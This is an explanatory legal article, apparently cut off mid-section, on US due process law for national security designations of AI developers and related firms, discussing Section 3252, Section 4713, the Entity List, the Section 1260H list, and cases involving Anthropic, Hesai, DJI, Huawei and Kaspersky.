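# Due process when governments designate AI developers or models as national security threats

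## What does it mean to designate an AI developer or model as a national security threat?

A national security designation is an official decision, made without a trial, that a named company, group or product is a security threat. Its legal consequences depend on which list the target is put on, and range from a ban on selling to one government department to a freeze on all the target's assets within the government's reach. Governments have designated terrorist organisations, banks, shipping companies and telecoms suppliers for decades. Since 2025 they have increasingly used the same powers against companies that build artificial intelligence or handle the hardware for it.

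In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, to the Entity List, its export blacklist. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) designated Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. US procurement law defines this as the risk that someone will use a supplier's product to sabotage, subvert or manipulate a government system. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's AI chips, and several related firms. It added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba the same day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

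Nearly all of these powers apply to a company or a piece of equipment, and they cover an AI model only as the company's product. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a particular model as having "systemic risk", but this gives the developer extra duties and does not exclude the model from the market.

### Prosecutions, purchasing decisions and general rules

An official who designates a company judges a risk, often a future one, and usually belongs to the same body that gathered the evidence. A prosecutor, by contrast, must prove to a court beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed a past act. For example, the committee behind the Megaspeed listing cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in the diversion of advanced chips. Its rule contains no finding that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List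 by Commerce* (2026) points out.

A designation is harder to distinguish from a customer's choice of another vendor, because a government is also a customer. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. The federal district court in San Francisco accepted this in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), even as it ruled against the department. A designation goes further because it excludes the company from a whole class of future business before anyone has compared bids. It can also bind others, such as a contractor who would have used the company's product in government work.

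Under ordinary US procurement law, officials can exclude a supplier through debarment, which they use mainly against contractors who have committed fraud or performed badly. Debarment gives the contractor notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), one of the two procurement laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, provides neither. The Northern District of California supposed that Congress left them out because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no due process rights to assert, an explanation that works less well when the supplier is American.

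A general safety rule differs again, because it applies to everyone who fits a description. The Commerce Department issued one in November 2026 that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American constitutional law has treated general rules and individual decisions differently for more than a century. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city had to hear landowners before charging each of them a share of the cost of paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that Colorado owed no individual hearing when it raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. The basic reason procedure matters more for designations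 than for rules is that a listed company has fewer allies and the decision depends on facts about that company. People who dislike a general rule can organise and vote, and the facts behind it rarely concern any one of them in particular.

### Why governments designate, and what happens to the target

One argument for acting without a trial is that a compromised component can do damage within hours, long before a trial that may take years is over. Section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, the other law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, therefore lets the head of an agency act first and give notice later when an urgent national security interest requires it.

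Prevention is a separate and stronger argument, because criminal courts can do little about sabotage that nobody has yet committed. In 2010 Congress concluded that the globalisation of the information technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack. It then passed the law that became Section 3252 so that the department could drop a doubtful supplier before an attack occurred.

Evidence about a foreign intelligence service tends to come from intercepted messages or informants, and showing it to the target could cut off those sources. Section 3252 allows the secretary to withhold the grounds for a decision after finding that disclosing them would be riskier than keeping them secret.

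These reasons deserve more weight in some decisions than in others. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had by June 2026 approved adding DeepSeek, China's best-known developer of open AI models, and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials who can delay a decision for diplomatic reasons, even good ones, will struggle to argue that they have no time to hear the company.

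The legal effects of a designation depend on the statute behind it. If a company is on the Entity List, exporters need a licence to send it anything that US export regulations cover, and the Commerce Department reviews applications under a presumption of denial. For an AI company, the main effect is losing access to advanced chips. Full financial sanctions freeze the target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the target.

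Companies on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's yearly public list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, face limits on receiving federal money. Judge Garcia (2026) described these limits in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The Pentagon may not buy from a listed company or from an entity that company controls, the Department of Homeland Security may not give a listed company federally funded contracts, grants or loans, and the Department of Energy may not support it.

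Private customers often react more strongly than the law requires, and sometimes sooner. ChinaTechNews reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators had asked for its sales records and about 17 months before the official listing. After the Pentagon's announcement, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. These are a litigant's forecasts, and nobody knows whether they would have come true, because a court order suspended the measures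 within a month. The customers' inquiries and the lost FDA work are better evidence because they had already happened.

Uncertainty about what a designation covers drives more customers away. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced on social media that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In court, the government's lawyers described a much narrower restriction. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the Section 3252 designation let contractors keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But contractors could not safely rely on these statements, because the parallel designation under Section 4713 works through a different contract clause. That clause covers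 anything the contractor uses in performing the contract, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The brief comes from trade associations on Anthropic's side, but its complaint that members spent weeks working out what they were allowed to do is plausible.

### The powers that can reach an AI developer

The table sets out seven US powers as they stood in late 2026. "District court" means a federal trial court.

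| Power | Who decides | Test | Notice to the target | Appeal | AI-related firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system; no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Statute requires none beforehand | District court, but no review if the secretary limits disclosure of the grounds | Anthropic (March 2026; district court found it unlawful in August 2026) |
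| Section 4713 | Head of any federal agency | Same necessity test; risk that "any person" will sabotage, manipulate or extract data from information technology | 30 days' notice and a chance to respond; afterwards in urgent cases | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Anthropic (March 2026; D.C. Circuit upheld it in September 2026) |
| Section 1260H list | Secretary of Defense | Company operates in the US and belongs to or works for the Chinese military, or contributes to China's "military-civil fusion" | Statute requires none; D.C. Circuit held in August 2026 that the Constitution does | District court | Hesai, sensors for self-driving cars (again on the June 2026 list) |
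| Entity List | End-User Review Committee of several departments | Specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the firm acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | None beforehand | Request to the same committee; very limited court review | Zhipu (January 2025); Megaspeed (November 2026) |
| Commerce's technology supply chain rules | Secretary of Commerce | Technology from a supplier under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Initial determination, then 30 days to respond | District court | Kaspersky (2024), which makes security software and is not an AI developer |
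| FCC Covered List | Federal Communications Commission (FCC), on a finding by Congress, the Commerce Department or a security agency | Equipment or service poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans | Statute requires none | Full commission, then a federal court of appeals | Hikvision, cameras with AI video analysis (2021) |
| Financial sanctions | Treasury, usually with the State Department, under a presidential order | Firm meets the criteria in the order | None beforehand | Petition to the Treasury; district court | SenseTime, facial recognition (2021; a ban on US investment, no asset freeze) |

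Sections 3252 and 4713 are similar, and the Pentagon issued nearly identical determinations under them, but they differ in scope and procedure. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" may do to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or the command of forces. Section 4713 is broader. It covers the acts of "any person" and almost every kind of information technology, and any agency can use it. It also has the better procedure, which the D.C. Circuit describes in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency head notifies the supplier, hears its response, and then explains in writing why the exclusion is necessary, why less intrusive measures are not enough, and which class of purchases it covers. In an urgent case, the notice and response come as soon as practicable after the agency has dealt with the emergency.

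Congress made Section 3252 easier to use in December 2024 by removing several requirements, which are listed in the amendment notes in the United States Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Before then, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence that found the risk "significant". The acquisition chief also had to concur in the decision. The secretary now has to consult only "procurement or other relevant officials", but must still make a written determination and send the responsible committees of Congress a notice that summarizes the risk assessment and discusses the less intrusive measures considered. The Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's own regulations still require the intelligence assessment.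 The main internal check on the power therefore now depends on a regulation that the department can rewrite.

Under the same statute, if the secretary formally limits disclosure of the grounds for an action, neither a federal court nor the Government Accountability Office, which hears bidders' protests, may review the action in a bid protest. The Code's wording leaves some doubt whether "in a bid protest" applies to both bodies or only to the Accountability Office. If it applies only to the Accountability Office, limiting disclosure would also prevent federal courts from reviewing the action in any type of case.

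The Entity List gives a designated company the least protection. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. Congress has also exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people sue federal agencies. A listed company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it cannot ask a judge to decide whether the evidence was adequate.

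The route of appeal can split a single dispute between courts. On 9 March 2026, five days after the formal notice, Anthropic filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit against the Section 4713 determination and a separate complaint in California, as Hickey (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The two courts reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit and has asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

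### Huawei and Kaspersky

Two older technology cases show how much or how little procedure can come before a designation.

In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, barred carriers from spending money from the Universal Service Fund on equipment from companies it designated as national security threats. The fund subsidises phone and internet service, much of it in rural areas, and pays out several billion dollars a year. In the same order, the commission made an "initial designation" of Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker. It cited the company's ties to the Chinese state and military, Chinese laws that oblige firms to assist the intelligence services, and security flaws in Huawei's products. Huawei and anyone else then had 30 days to comment. A bureau of the commission issued the final designation in June 2020, and the full commission affirmed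 it that December.

Huawei challenged the 2019 order in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit and lost in June 2021 (*Huawei Technologies USA v. FCC*). The judges were uneasy about a telecoms regulator judging national security, but they upheld the rule because the security of communications networks is within the commission's field and because it had taken advice from agencies with the relevant expertise. They declined to rule on Huawei's initial designation because it was not yet final and had no legal effect when Huawei sued.

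Huawei thus saw a written case and could answer it before any subsidy stopped, which is more than most of the powers in the table guarantee. It got no live hearing and could not question witnesses, and the commission was both accuser and judge. Publishing a proposal gives outsiders a chance to correct it but also spreads the accusation, as happened with Huawei's initial designation. The press reported in November 2019 that the US government considered Huawei a security threat, and much of the damage to the company's reputation was done before its answer could be considered.

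Kaspersky, the Russian maker of antivirus software, first faced a similar administrative process. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to find the company's products on their systems and to start removing them after 90 days, and it gave Kaspersky an opportunity to respond in the meantime. Congress went further in December 2017, passing a statute that barred the entire federal government from using anything Kaspersky had made, in whole or in part.

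Kaspersky sued, arguing that the statute was a bill of attainder, meaning a law that singles out a person or group and punishes them without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit accepted that Congress had singled the company out and asked whether it had also punished it. Judges decide this by considering whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Congress had heard evidence that the Russian government could exploit that access with or without the company's cooperation. The court found that removing the software was a reasonable way to protect federal systems. Kaspersky objected that a general rule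 for all risky software would have served the same purpose, but the court replied that Congress need not deal with every threat at once. The court also considered the loss of one customer, even a very large one, to be very different from the bans on whole professions that earlier courts had struck down.

Kaspersky's suit against the department's order also failed, because the statute would have kept its products out of government even if the court had cancelled the order. A target that Congress names in a statute therefore has very little basis for a challenge. Congress has no duty to notify it, and a judge has no file of evidence to examine. The court is left to decide whether the law is a punishment, and a company can lose on that question even if Congress has overestimated the danger it poses.

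### The basic law

In the United States, due process starts with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Corporations count as persons here. Procedural due process concerns how the government decides rather than the substance of the decision. Its core requirements are notice and a hearing before the decision takes effect, so that the target learns what is proposed and on what grounds, and can answer. The hearing can be just an exchange of letters.

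How much process a particular decision requires depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped after a review on paper. The Court held that he had no right to an oral hearing beforehand. Mathews balancing, as lawyers call the test, weighs three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of an erroneous decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
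- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

For an AI developer, the private interest may be most of its public-sector revenue. The government will cite urgency and the need to protect its secrets. How much additional procedure would reduce the risk of error depends on the kind of fact in dispute. If the evidence is an intercepted message between a foreign ministry and its agent, a company that was not party to the message can add little by replying. But a company knows whether it can alter a model after delivery, and it can document the answer. The Pentagon first justified its action against Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could tamper with deployed models, then backed away from that claim during the lawsuit. Sending the company a letter before the decision would have burdened the Pentagon very little.

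A company must show that it has lost something the Constitution protects before a court will weigh the competing interests. Under the US rule known as stigma-plus, official damage to reputation triggers due process only when it comes with a loss of legal status or of the ability to practise one's trade. Garcia traced the rule to a 1971 case in which a police chief posted a woman's name in the liquor shops of her town, which both disgraced her and made it illegal to sell her alcohol.

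Apart from constitutional claims, a court can review whether the agency had adequate grounds for its decision. The judge does not hold a new trial but reviews the administrative record, meaning the documents on which the agency based its decision, and generally ignores justifications that officials offer later. Under the substantial evidence standard, a finding of fact stands if a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate. This requires much less proof than the balance of probabilities used in civil trials. The arbitrary and capricious standard applies mainly to the agency's reasoning. Under the test that the Northern District of California quoted, an agency fails this standard if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

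Suppose an agency lists a chip distributor for smuggling, based on one customs record and one informant. A judge who privately doubts the informant may still have to accept the finding, because a reasonable official could have believed the informant. But if the file also contains an independent audit that accounts for every chip, and the agency never mentions it, the decision is vulnerable to challenge under the arbitrary and capricious standard.

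Courts demand even less of the government when it invokes national security. Judges defer to the executive on questions of danger because they lack its intelligence and experience, and because voters can hold a president responsible for a mistake. When Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit in April 2026 to suspend the Section 4713 determination, the court refused. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the Pentagon's AI supply during an armed conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Northern District of California also acknowledged that it owed the government deference, and four months later wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Judges defer most when an official predicts what a foreign power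 or a supplier might do. They defer much less on what a statute means or whether the official took the steps it requires, since they can answer those questions without an intelligence briefing.

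## When must a developer be told of the case against it and heard?

The U.S. government must normally send a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply in writing before a designation becomes final. A company is entitled to this only if it has some presence in the United States and stands to lose something the Constitution protects. American courts developed most of these rules in cases about terrorist lists, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied them to the Section 1260H list.

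### Foreign developers without a US foothold

An American corporation has a right to due process even if all its owners are foreign. Ralls, a Delaware company whose two owners were Chinese nationals, bought four companies in 2012 to build wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions, judged the purchase a security threat, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

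A foreign organisation must have property or a presence in the United States to claim a constitutional right to notice and a hearing. In October 1997 the Secretary of State designated the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a Sri Lankan separatist group, as foreign terrorist organisations. Both complained that they had received no notice or hearing. They relied on *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), a case about groups that the Attorney General had listed as Communist, in which four Supreme Court justices wrote that due process required both. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (1999) because the groups in the earlier case were American, whereas a foreign entity "without property or presence in this country has no constitutional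 rights". The two groups had only the rights in the terrorism statute, mainly the right to have a court check whether the file supported the Secretary's findings. The file was all hearsay, and the judges said they had no way of knowing whether it was true.

The People's Mojahedin did better two years later because the State Department had concluded that the National Council of Resistance of Iran was the same organisation under another name. The council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. After also reading the classified file, the D.C. Circuit found in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001) that the council had substantial connections with the United States, though it declined to say how substantial such connections must be in general. Because the government insisted that the two groups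 were one, the court counted the council's presence for both.

Five days after that ruling, Irish republican groups that the State Department had listed as aliases of the Real IRA asked for the same treatment. Their American members had rented post office boxes and used a bank account to send money to Ireland. But neither group controlled any property in the United States, and the D.C. Circuit held in *32 County Sovereignty Committee, et al. v. Department of State* (2002) that the department owed them no particular procedure.

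A foreign AI laboratory could therefore have millions of American users and no right to be heard. Suppose it publishes a model that American companies download and run on their own machines, but has no US subsidiary, office or bank account. Those companies' computers probably do not give the laboratory a presence in the United States, since members' post office boxes did not amount to one. A laboratory that sells online access to its model has a somewhat better argument, because it may hold money or rent servers in the United States, but none of these cases involved such a business.

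This gap matters most for the Entity List, because a constitutional claim is one of the few that a listed company can bring. It matters less under Section 1260H, which covers only companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. When the Pentagon lists a company under that law, it has already found some American activity, so it would struggle to argue in court that the company has no US presence. Hesai sued together with its US subsidiary, and Garcia treated both as having the right without discussing where they were based.

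The court defended the rule by comparing it to an embargo, since nobody thinks the United States must hear a foreign state before refusing to trade with it. This is a fair point about sovereignty, but whether a company has an office in Washington has little bearing on whether the accusation against it is true. The rule is also easy to satisfy, because a foreign developer that fears designation can set up a US subsidiary and open a bank account beforehand. This would not automatically give the parent the subsidiary's rights, but officials who designate the two as a single enterprise could run into the problem that the State Department had with the Iranian council.

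### What the company must stand to lose

A company with property at stake has the easiest case. The Iranian groups relied on the council's bank account, which the designation would freeze, and Ralls relied on the companies it had bought. The government argued that Ralls had given up any claim by completing the purchase without first seeking approval. Wakeman (2014) explains in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* that the court rejected this argument because the committee's regulations let buyers notify it before or after a deal.

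Most designations of AI companies seize no property. The company loses its good name and some future customers, so it must rely on the stigma-plus rule, under which official damage to a reputation triggers due process only if it also changes a legal right. The rule comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had put up signs in liquor shops forbidding sales to a woman. This took away her legal right to buy alcohol, and the Court held that he should have given her notice and a hearing. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a flyer naming people as "active shoplifters", and the Court held that this did not trigger due process because the flyer changed nobody's legal rights.

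The D.C. Circuit has since recognised two ways for a company to show the "plus":

- **Automatic exclusion:** the designation formally bars the company from some category of future government contracts.
- **Broad preclusion:** the stigma is so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its trade, whatever the law says.

Broad preclusion is hard to prove, but Old Dominion Dairy did so in 1980. Nearly all its business came from government contracts, and a finding that it "lacked integrity" effectively put it out of business.

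DJI, the Chinese drone maker, made the same argument against its place on the Section 1260H list and lost on 14 August 2026. The Pentagon had listed it in October 2022, January 2024 and January 2025, each time without advance notice. DJI told the court that two major customers had stopped buying from it, several US states had banned their agencies from using its drones, and the Pentagon could no longer buy them. The D.C. Circuit accepted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that DJI might have lost some business as a result, but found its losses well short of what the test requires. DJI was still the market leader after years on the list, and the court cited testimony that it held 90 per cent of the global consumer market.

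Hesai won four days later by arguing that listed companies are automatically excluded from federal contracts and funding. Garcia, who wrote both opinions, held that this exclusion supplied the "plus". The Pentagon objected that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it wanted. Garcia answered that being disqualified from consideration is itself the loss, and that the Supreme Court in *Constantineau* never asked whether the woman barred from buying alcohol had planned to buy any.

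DJI was subject to the same bars as Hesai and could have made the same argument. It mentioned that it could not sell to the Pentagon, but only as evidence that it was losing its trade. Its brief quoted the two-part test but replaced the part about automatic exclusion with an ellipsis. The D.C. Circuit held that DJI had therefore forfeited the point, and never considered whether the Pentagon should have given DJI notice. The ruling is weak authority for denying notice to anyone else on the list. Nothing in it appears to prevent DJI from making the better argument against its latest listing, in June 2026.

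The two tests produce odd results when applied to AI developers. A start-up that sells only to the military could probably show broad preclusion, as the dairy did, but a large developer with mostly private customers probably could not, even if it lost far more money. Either could try to show automatic exclusion instead, but that test is formal, and a company could pass it without ever having wanted a government contract. Garcia left open whether a company would still qualify if it disclaimed all interest in government contracts or if such contracts had almost nothing to do with its business.

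The test of automatic exclusion should also cover Sections 3252 and 4713, since both are meant to keep suppliers out of government purchases. The Entity List works differently, but it resembles the liquor-shop case because it forbids others to sell certain things to the named party without a licence. A listed company with a US foothold could argue that it has lost the right to buy chips on the same terms as everyone else. But if a defence secretary merely told reporters that a model was dangerous, the developer would be in the same position as the people on the shoplifting flyer.

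### What the government must send, and when

In the Iranian council's case, the D.C. Circuit (2001) considered separately what process the government owed and when it owed it. The State Department had argued that Mathews balancing let it wait to hear the groups until after it had designated them. The court went through the three factors and found that the department had said almost nothing about timing.

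On the private interest, the department argued that a bank account matters less than the house in an earlier case, where the Supreme Court had required a hearing before the government seized it. The court replied that protection for a very important interest does not show that lesser interests have none. On the risk of error, the department noted that the Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Treasury and inform congressional leaders seven days in advance. The court said that involving more officials may well lead to a sounder result, but that telling them is no substitute for telling the target. The same reply would apply to several AI powers, since consultation inside government is the main safeguard in Section 3252.

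The department's best argument was national security, which the court agreed was a compelling interest that justified withholding classified evidence. But the court could not see why the need for secrecy should also delay the hearing. As an illustration, it drafted a short letter in which the Secretary tells a group that it is being considered for designation, encloses a summary of the unclassified record and invites the group to submit evidence in reply. The judges did not see how such a letter would harm foreign policy.

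Under the resulting rule, officials who have tentatively decided to designate a target must tell it what they plan to do, disclose the unclassified material they propose to rely on, and then let it answer, at least in writing, before they make the decision final. The target has no right to a trial-like hearing, and the court set no minimum number of days for the reply.

In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit made clear that a target must be able to see what it has to answer, as well as be heard. The People's Mojahedin had asked in July 2008 to come off the list, saying that it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to US forces in Iraq in 2003. It added to its petition three times and met officials in October 2008. The Secretary refused in January 2009 and informed the group the day before publishing the decision.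 Only afterwards did the group receive a heavily redacted 20-page summary of the evidence. The court held that this process fell short because the group never had a chance to rebut the file that officials were compiling against it.

The group saw some of the material against it only after it had sued. The State Department declassified more material twice during the case, the first time on the day the group's opening brief was due. The new documents included a claim that the group had trained women to carry out suicide attacks in Karbala. The group called this implausible, but by then it could say so only to judges, who do not decide whether such reports are true. The department also argued that the statute's 180-day limit left too little time to declassify documents before deciding. The court replied that "Time constraints, however, cannot override constitutional constraints".

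For the new decision, the judges told the Secretary to say which sources she believed and which part of the legal test each one supported. It was unclear from the file, for example, whether a fraud indictment over the group's fundraising was meant to show terrorist activity or only the capability or intent to commit it. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if a Pentagon file listed a research grant from a Chinese ministry. The grant might be evidence of an affiliation with the ministry or of state assistance, and the company would need different documents to answer each charge.

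*Ralls* extended the rule to a decision by the president. The company had been able to submit evidence to the committee but had not seen the evidence against it. A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action, but the judges read it as still allowing constitutional challenges to the procedure. The trial court then ordered the committee to disclose its unclassified evidence, let Ralls rebut it in writing and send the president a new recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. In November 2014, four months after the appeal ruling, the committee handed over 3,487 pages, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The government could therefore release a great deal without revealing secrets, even in a case that reached the president.

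DJI's case shows why a company should be able to respond before the decision is made. The Pentagon relied partly on a news article about subsidies for companies that hold a certain Chinese government title, as DJI did. DJI's lawyers said in their brief that the company had never received any assistance through the title, but the judges gave this no weight because a lawyer's assertion cannot outweigh the evidence in the file. With notice, DJI could have put its financial accounts in the file, and the Pentagon would have had to address them.

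Private notice also gives a company time to fix a problem before anyone accuses it in public. Wakeman reports that the foreign investment committee conducted 168 full investigations between 2008 and 2012, and that companies withdrew from 38 of them. The Ralls case was the only one in those years that reached the president. A developer that learns of a planned listing might similarly replace an investor or drop a supplier. But officials can also use the threat of a public listing to win concessions without anyone testing their evidence. Disclosing the evidence with the warning reduces this danger, because the company can at least judge how strong the case is.

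### When the government may act first

The government may postpone notice if it shows a "particularized" need, meaning a reason why warning this target would do harm. The 2001 ruling gave the example of the Palestine Information Office in the United States. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit had let the State Department close that office without a prior hearing, because international relations can change suddenly and the executive may have to act at once. The Pentagon's lawyers in Hesai's case relied on *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because the owner could otherwise have sailed it away, hidden it or destroyed it.

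Money is easy to move, so asset freezes are a natural exception to the requirement of a hearing beforehand. The terrorism statute separates the freeze from the designation. Once the Secretary of State has notified Congress of a planned designation, the Treasury may order banks to block the group's funds, as the D.C. Circuit explained in 1999. The government can therefore freeze the money first and still hear the group before designating it. This would be a sensible model for other lists, though the court has not required it.

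The Pentagon argued in Hesai's case that companies would hide their ties to foreign governments if warned, for example by spinning off assets into new firms or concealing their ownership. Garcia found this too general because the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company, would do any of this in response to a letter. Hesai had also been on the list since January 2024, so it already knew of the Pentagon's interest when the department withdrew that listing and replaced it with a new one in October.

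His reasons are convincing for Hesai but less convincing for a private company that no official has ever named. In 2001 the court conceded that warning a group for the first time might do harm that judges would not immediately see, and it left open the possibility that the government could withhold all notice in such a case. But the Pentagon's argument has a weakness whoever the target is, because officials already hold the evidence by the time they send the letter, and a company cannot remove a corporate filing or news article from the government's file. A new name would not offer much protection either, because the court held in the same case that the Secretary of State can designate a terrorist group under whatever name it uses.

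The rule is hardest to defend when a supplier really is hostile and its product is already running inside a government network. If an AI model can read files and run programs there, and its developer can still update it, a warning could give the developer time to steal data or plant a fault. But officials can usually cut off the model's access first, as any customer can stop using a product, and then notify the developer. Surprise is necessary only where the government does not control the system, such as on a contractor's network. In that case, the government could issue an immediate temporary order and then hold a hearing on whether to make it permanent.

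A chip smuggler is a better example, because cutting off government access does nothing to stop it. A distributor that learns it is about to lose its supply can order as many chips as possible and ship them abroad before the designation takes effect. The yacht case fits well here, because prior notice could defeat the designation's purpose. But officials would still need evidence that the particular distributor did not already expect to be designated. Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed long before the Commerce Department did, so the department's action would have come as little surprise.

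Even when an emergency justifies acting first, the government must still hold the hearing later. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that a lawsuit cannot replace that hearing, because judges look only at whether the existing file supports the decision. The target must get a chance to add to that file. The court required officials to justify the delay with an "adequate showing to the court", but did not say whether they must do so before the designation or can wait until the target sues. If they can wait, they can in practice designate first whenever they are willing to risk losing in court.

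### Why the missing notice was not harmless

Courts often excuse a procedural mistake that could not have changed the outcome. The trial judge in Hesai's case excused the lack of notice because the company had not shown that it was harmed. On appeal, the Pentagon added that Hesai had still not identified the evidence it would have submitted. This objection has some merit, since Hesai had seen the unclassified record by then and could have said what was wrong with it.

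Garcia rejected that argument for two reasons. The October 2024 decision contained grounds and evidence that the first listing did not, so Hesai could not have prepared its answer from what it already knew. And when an agency skips a required procedure entirely, courts do not call the error harmless if its effect is at all uncertain. He relied on the 2001 ruling, in which the judges had no reason to think the Iranian groups could have changed the Secretary's mind but would not presume that they couldn't have. The court still left Hesai's listing in force while the Pentagon reconsiders it.

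There is a good practical reason not to make the company prove that its answer would have changed the result. An official who has not yet decided can be persuaded by evidence that would never be enough to overturn a finished decision under the substantial evidence standard. Requiring that proof would let officials skip the hearing whenever they had a moderately strong file, which is when they are most likely to feel sure of themselves.

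The State Department made a different version of the argument in 2010. It said that its main evidence was classified, so showing the group the rest would have made no difference. But its lawyer admitted at the hearing that the Secretary had relied on the record as a whole. The D.C. Circuit added that a convincing answer to the unclassified evidence might also have changed her view of the classified evidence. For example, if a company proves that a newspaper report about its ownership is wrong, an official might reconsider an informant's claim that matches the report.

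The error can still be harmless. In *Kahane Chai v. Department of State* (2006), the court excused a lack of notice because the government had offered to let the groups inspect and add to the record and then to decide the matter afresh. Judge Karen Henderson suggested in her separate opinion in the 2010 case that the error could also be harmless if the Secretary had relied only on classified evidence that was strong enough to support the designation by itself. She thought the classified evidence was strong enough, but she joined the other judges because she was not confident that the Secretary had relied on it alone.

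## How much evidence does a designation need, and how closely do courts check it?

Under the substantial evidence standard, an agency needs little proof, and even less when the subject is national security. But companies on the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies have won in court several times since 2021. They won when officials had misread the statute or their own sources, or had given no reason that a judge could examine.

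### Xiaomi and Luokung

In January 2021, six days before the end of Donald Trump's first term, the Pentagon listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". It used Section 1237, a 1998 law that preceded Section 1260H and that the department had left unused for most of the years since. A November 2020 executive order barred Americans from buying shares in listed companies. The law covered any company owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a Chinese ministry, and any company owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with China's defence industry.

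The Pentagon explained the listing only after Xiaomi sued, when it produced a two-page memo relying on two facts from the company's annual report. First, Xiaomi had a five-year plan to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon considers essential to modern military operations. Second, its founder, Lei Jun, had received the title "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which helps manage cooperation between civilian firms and the military.

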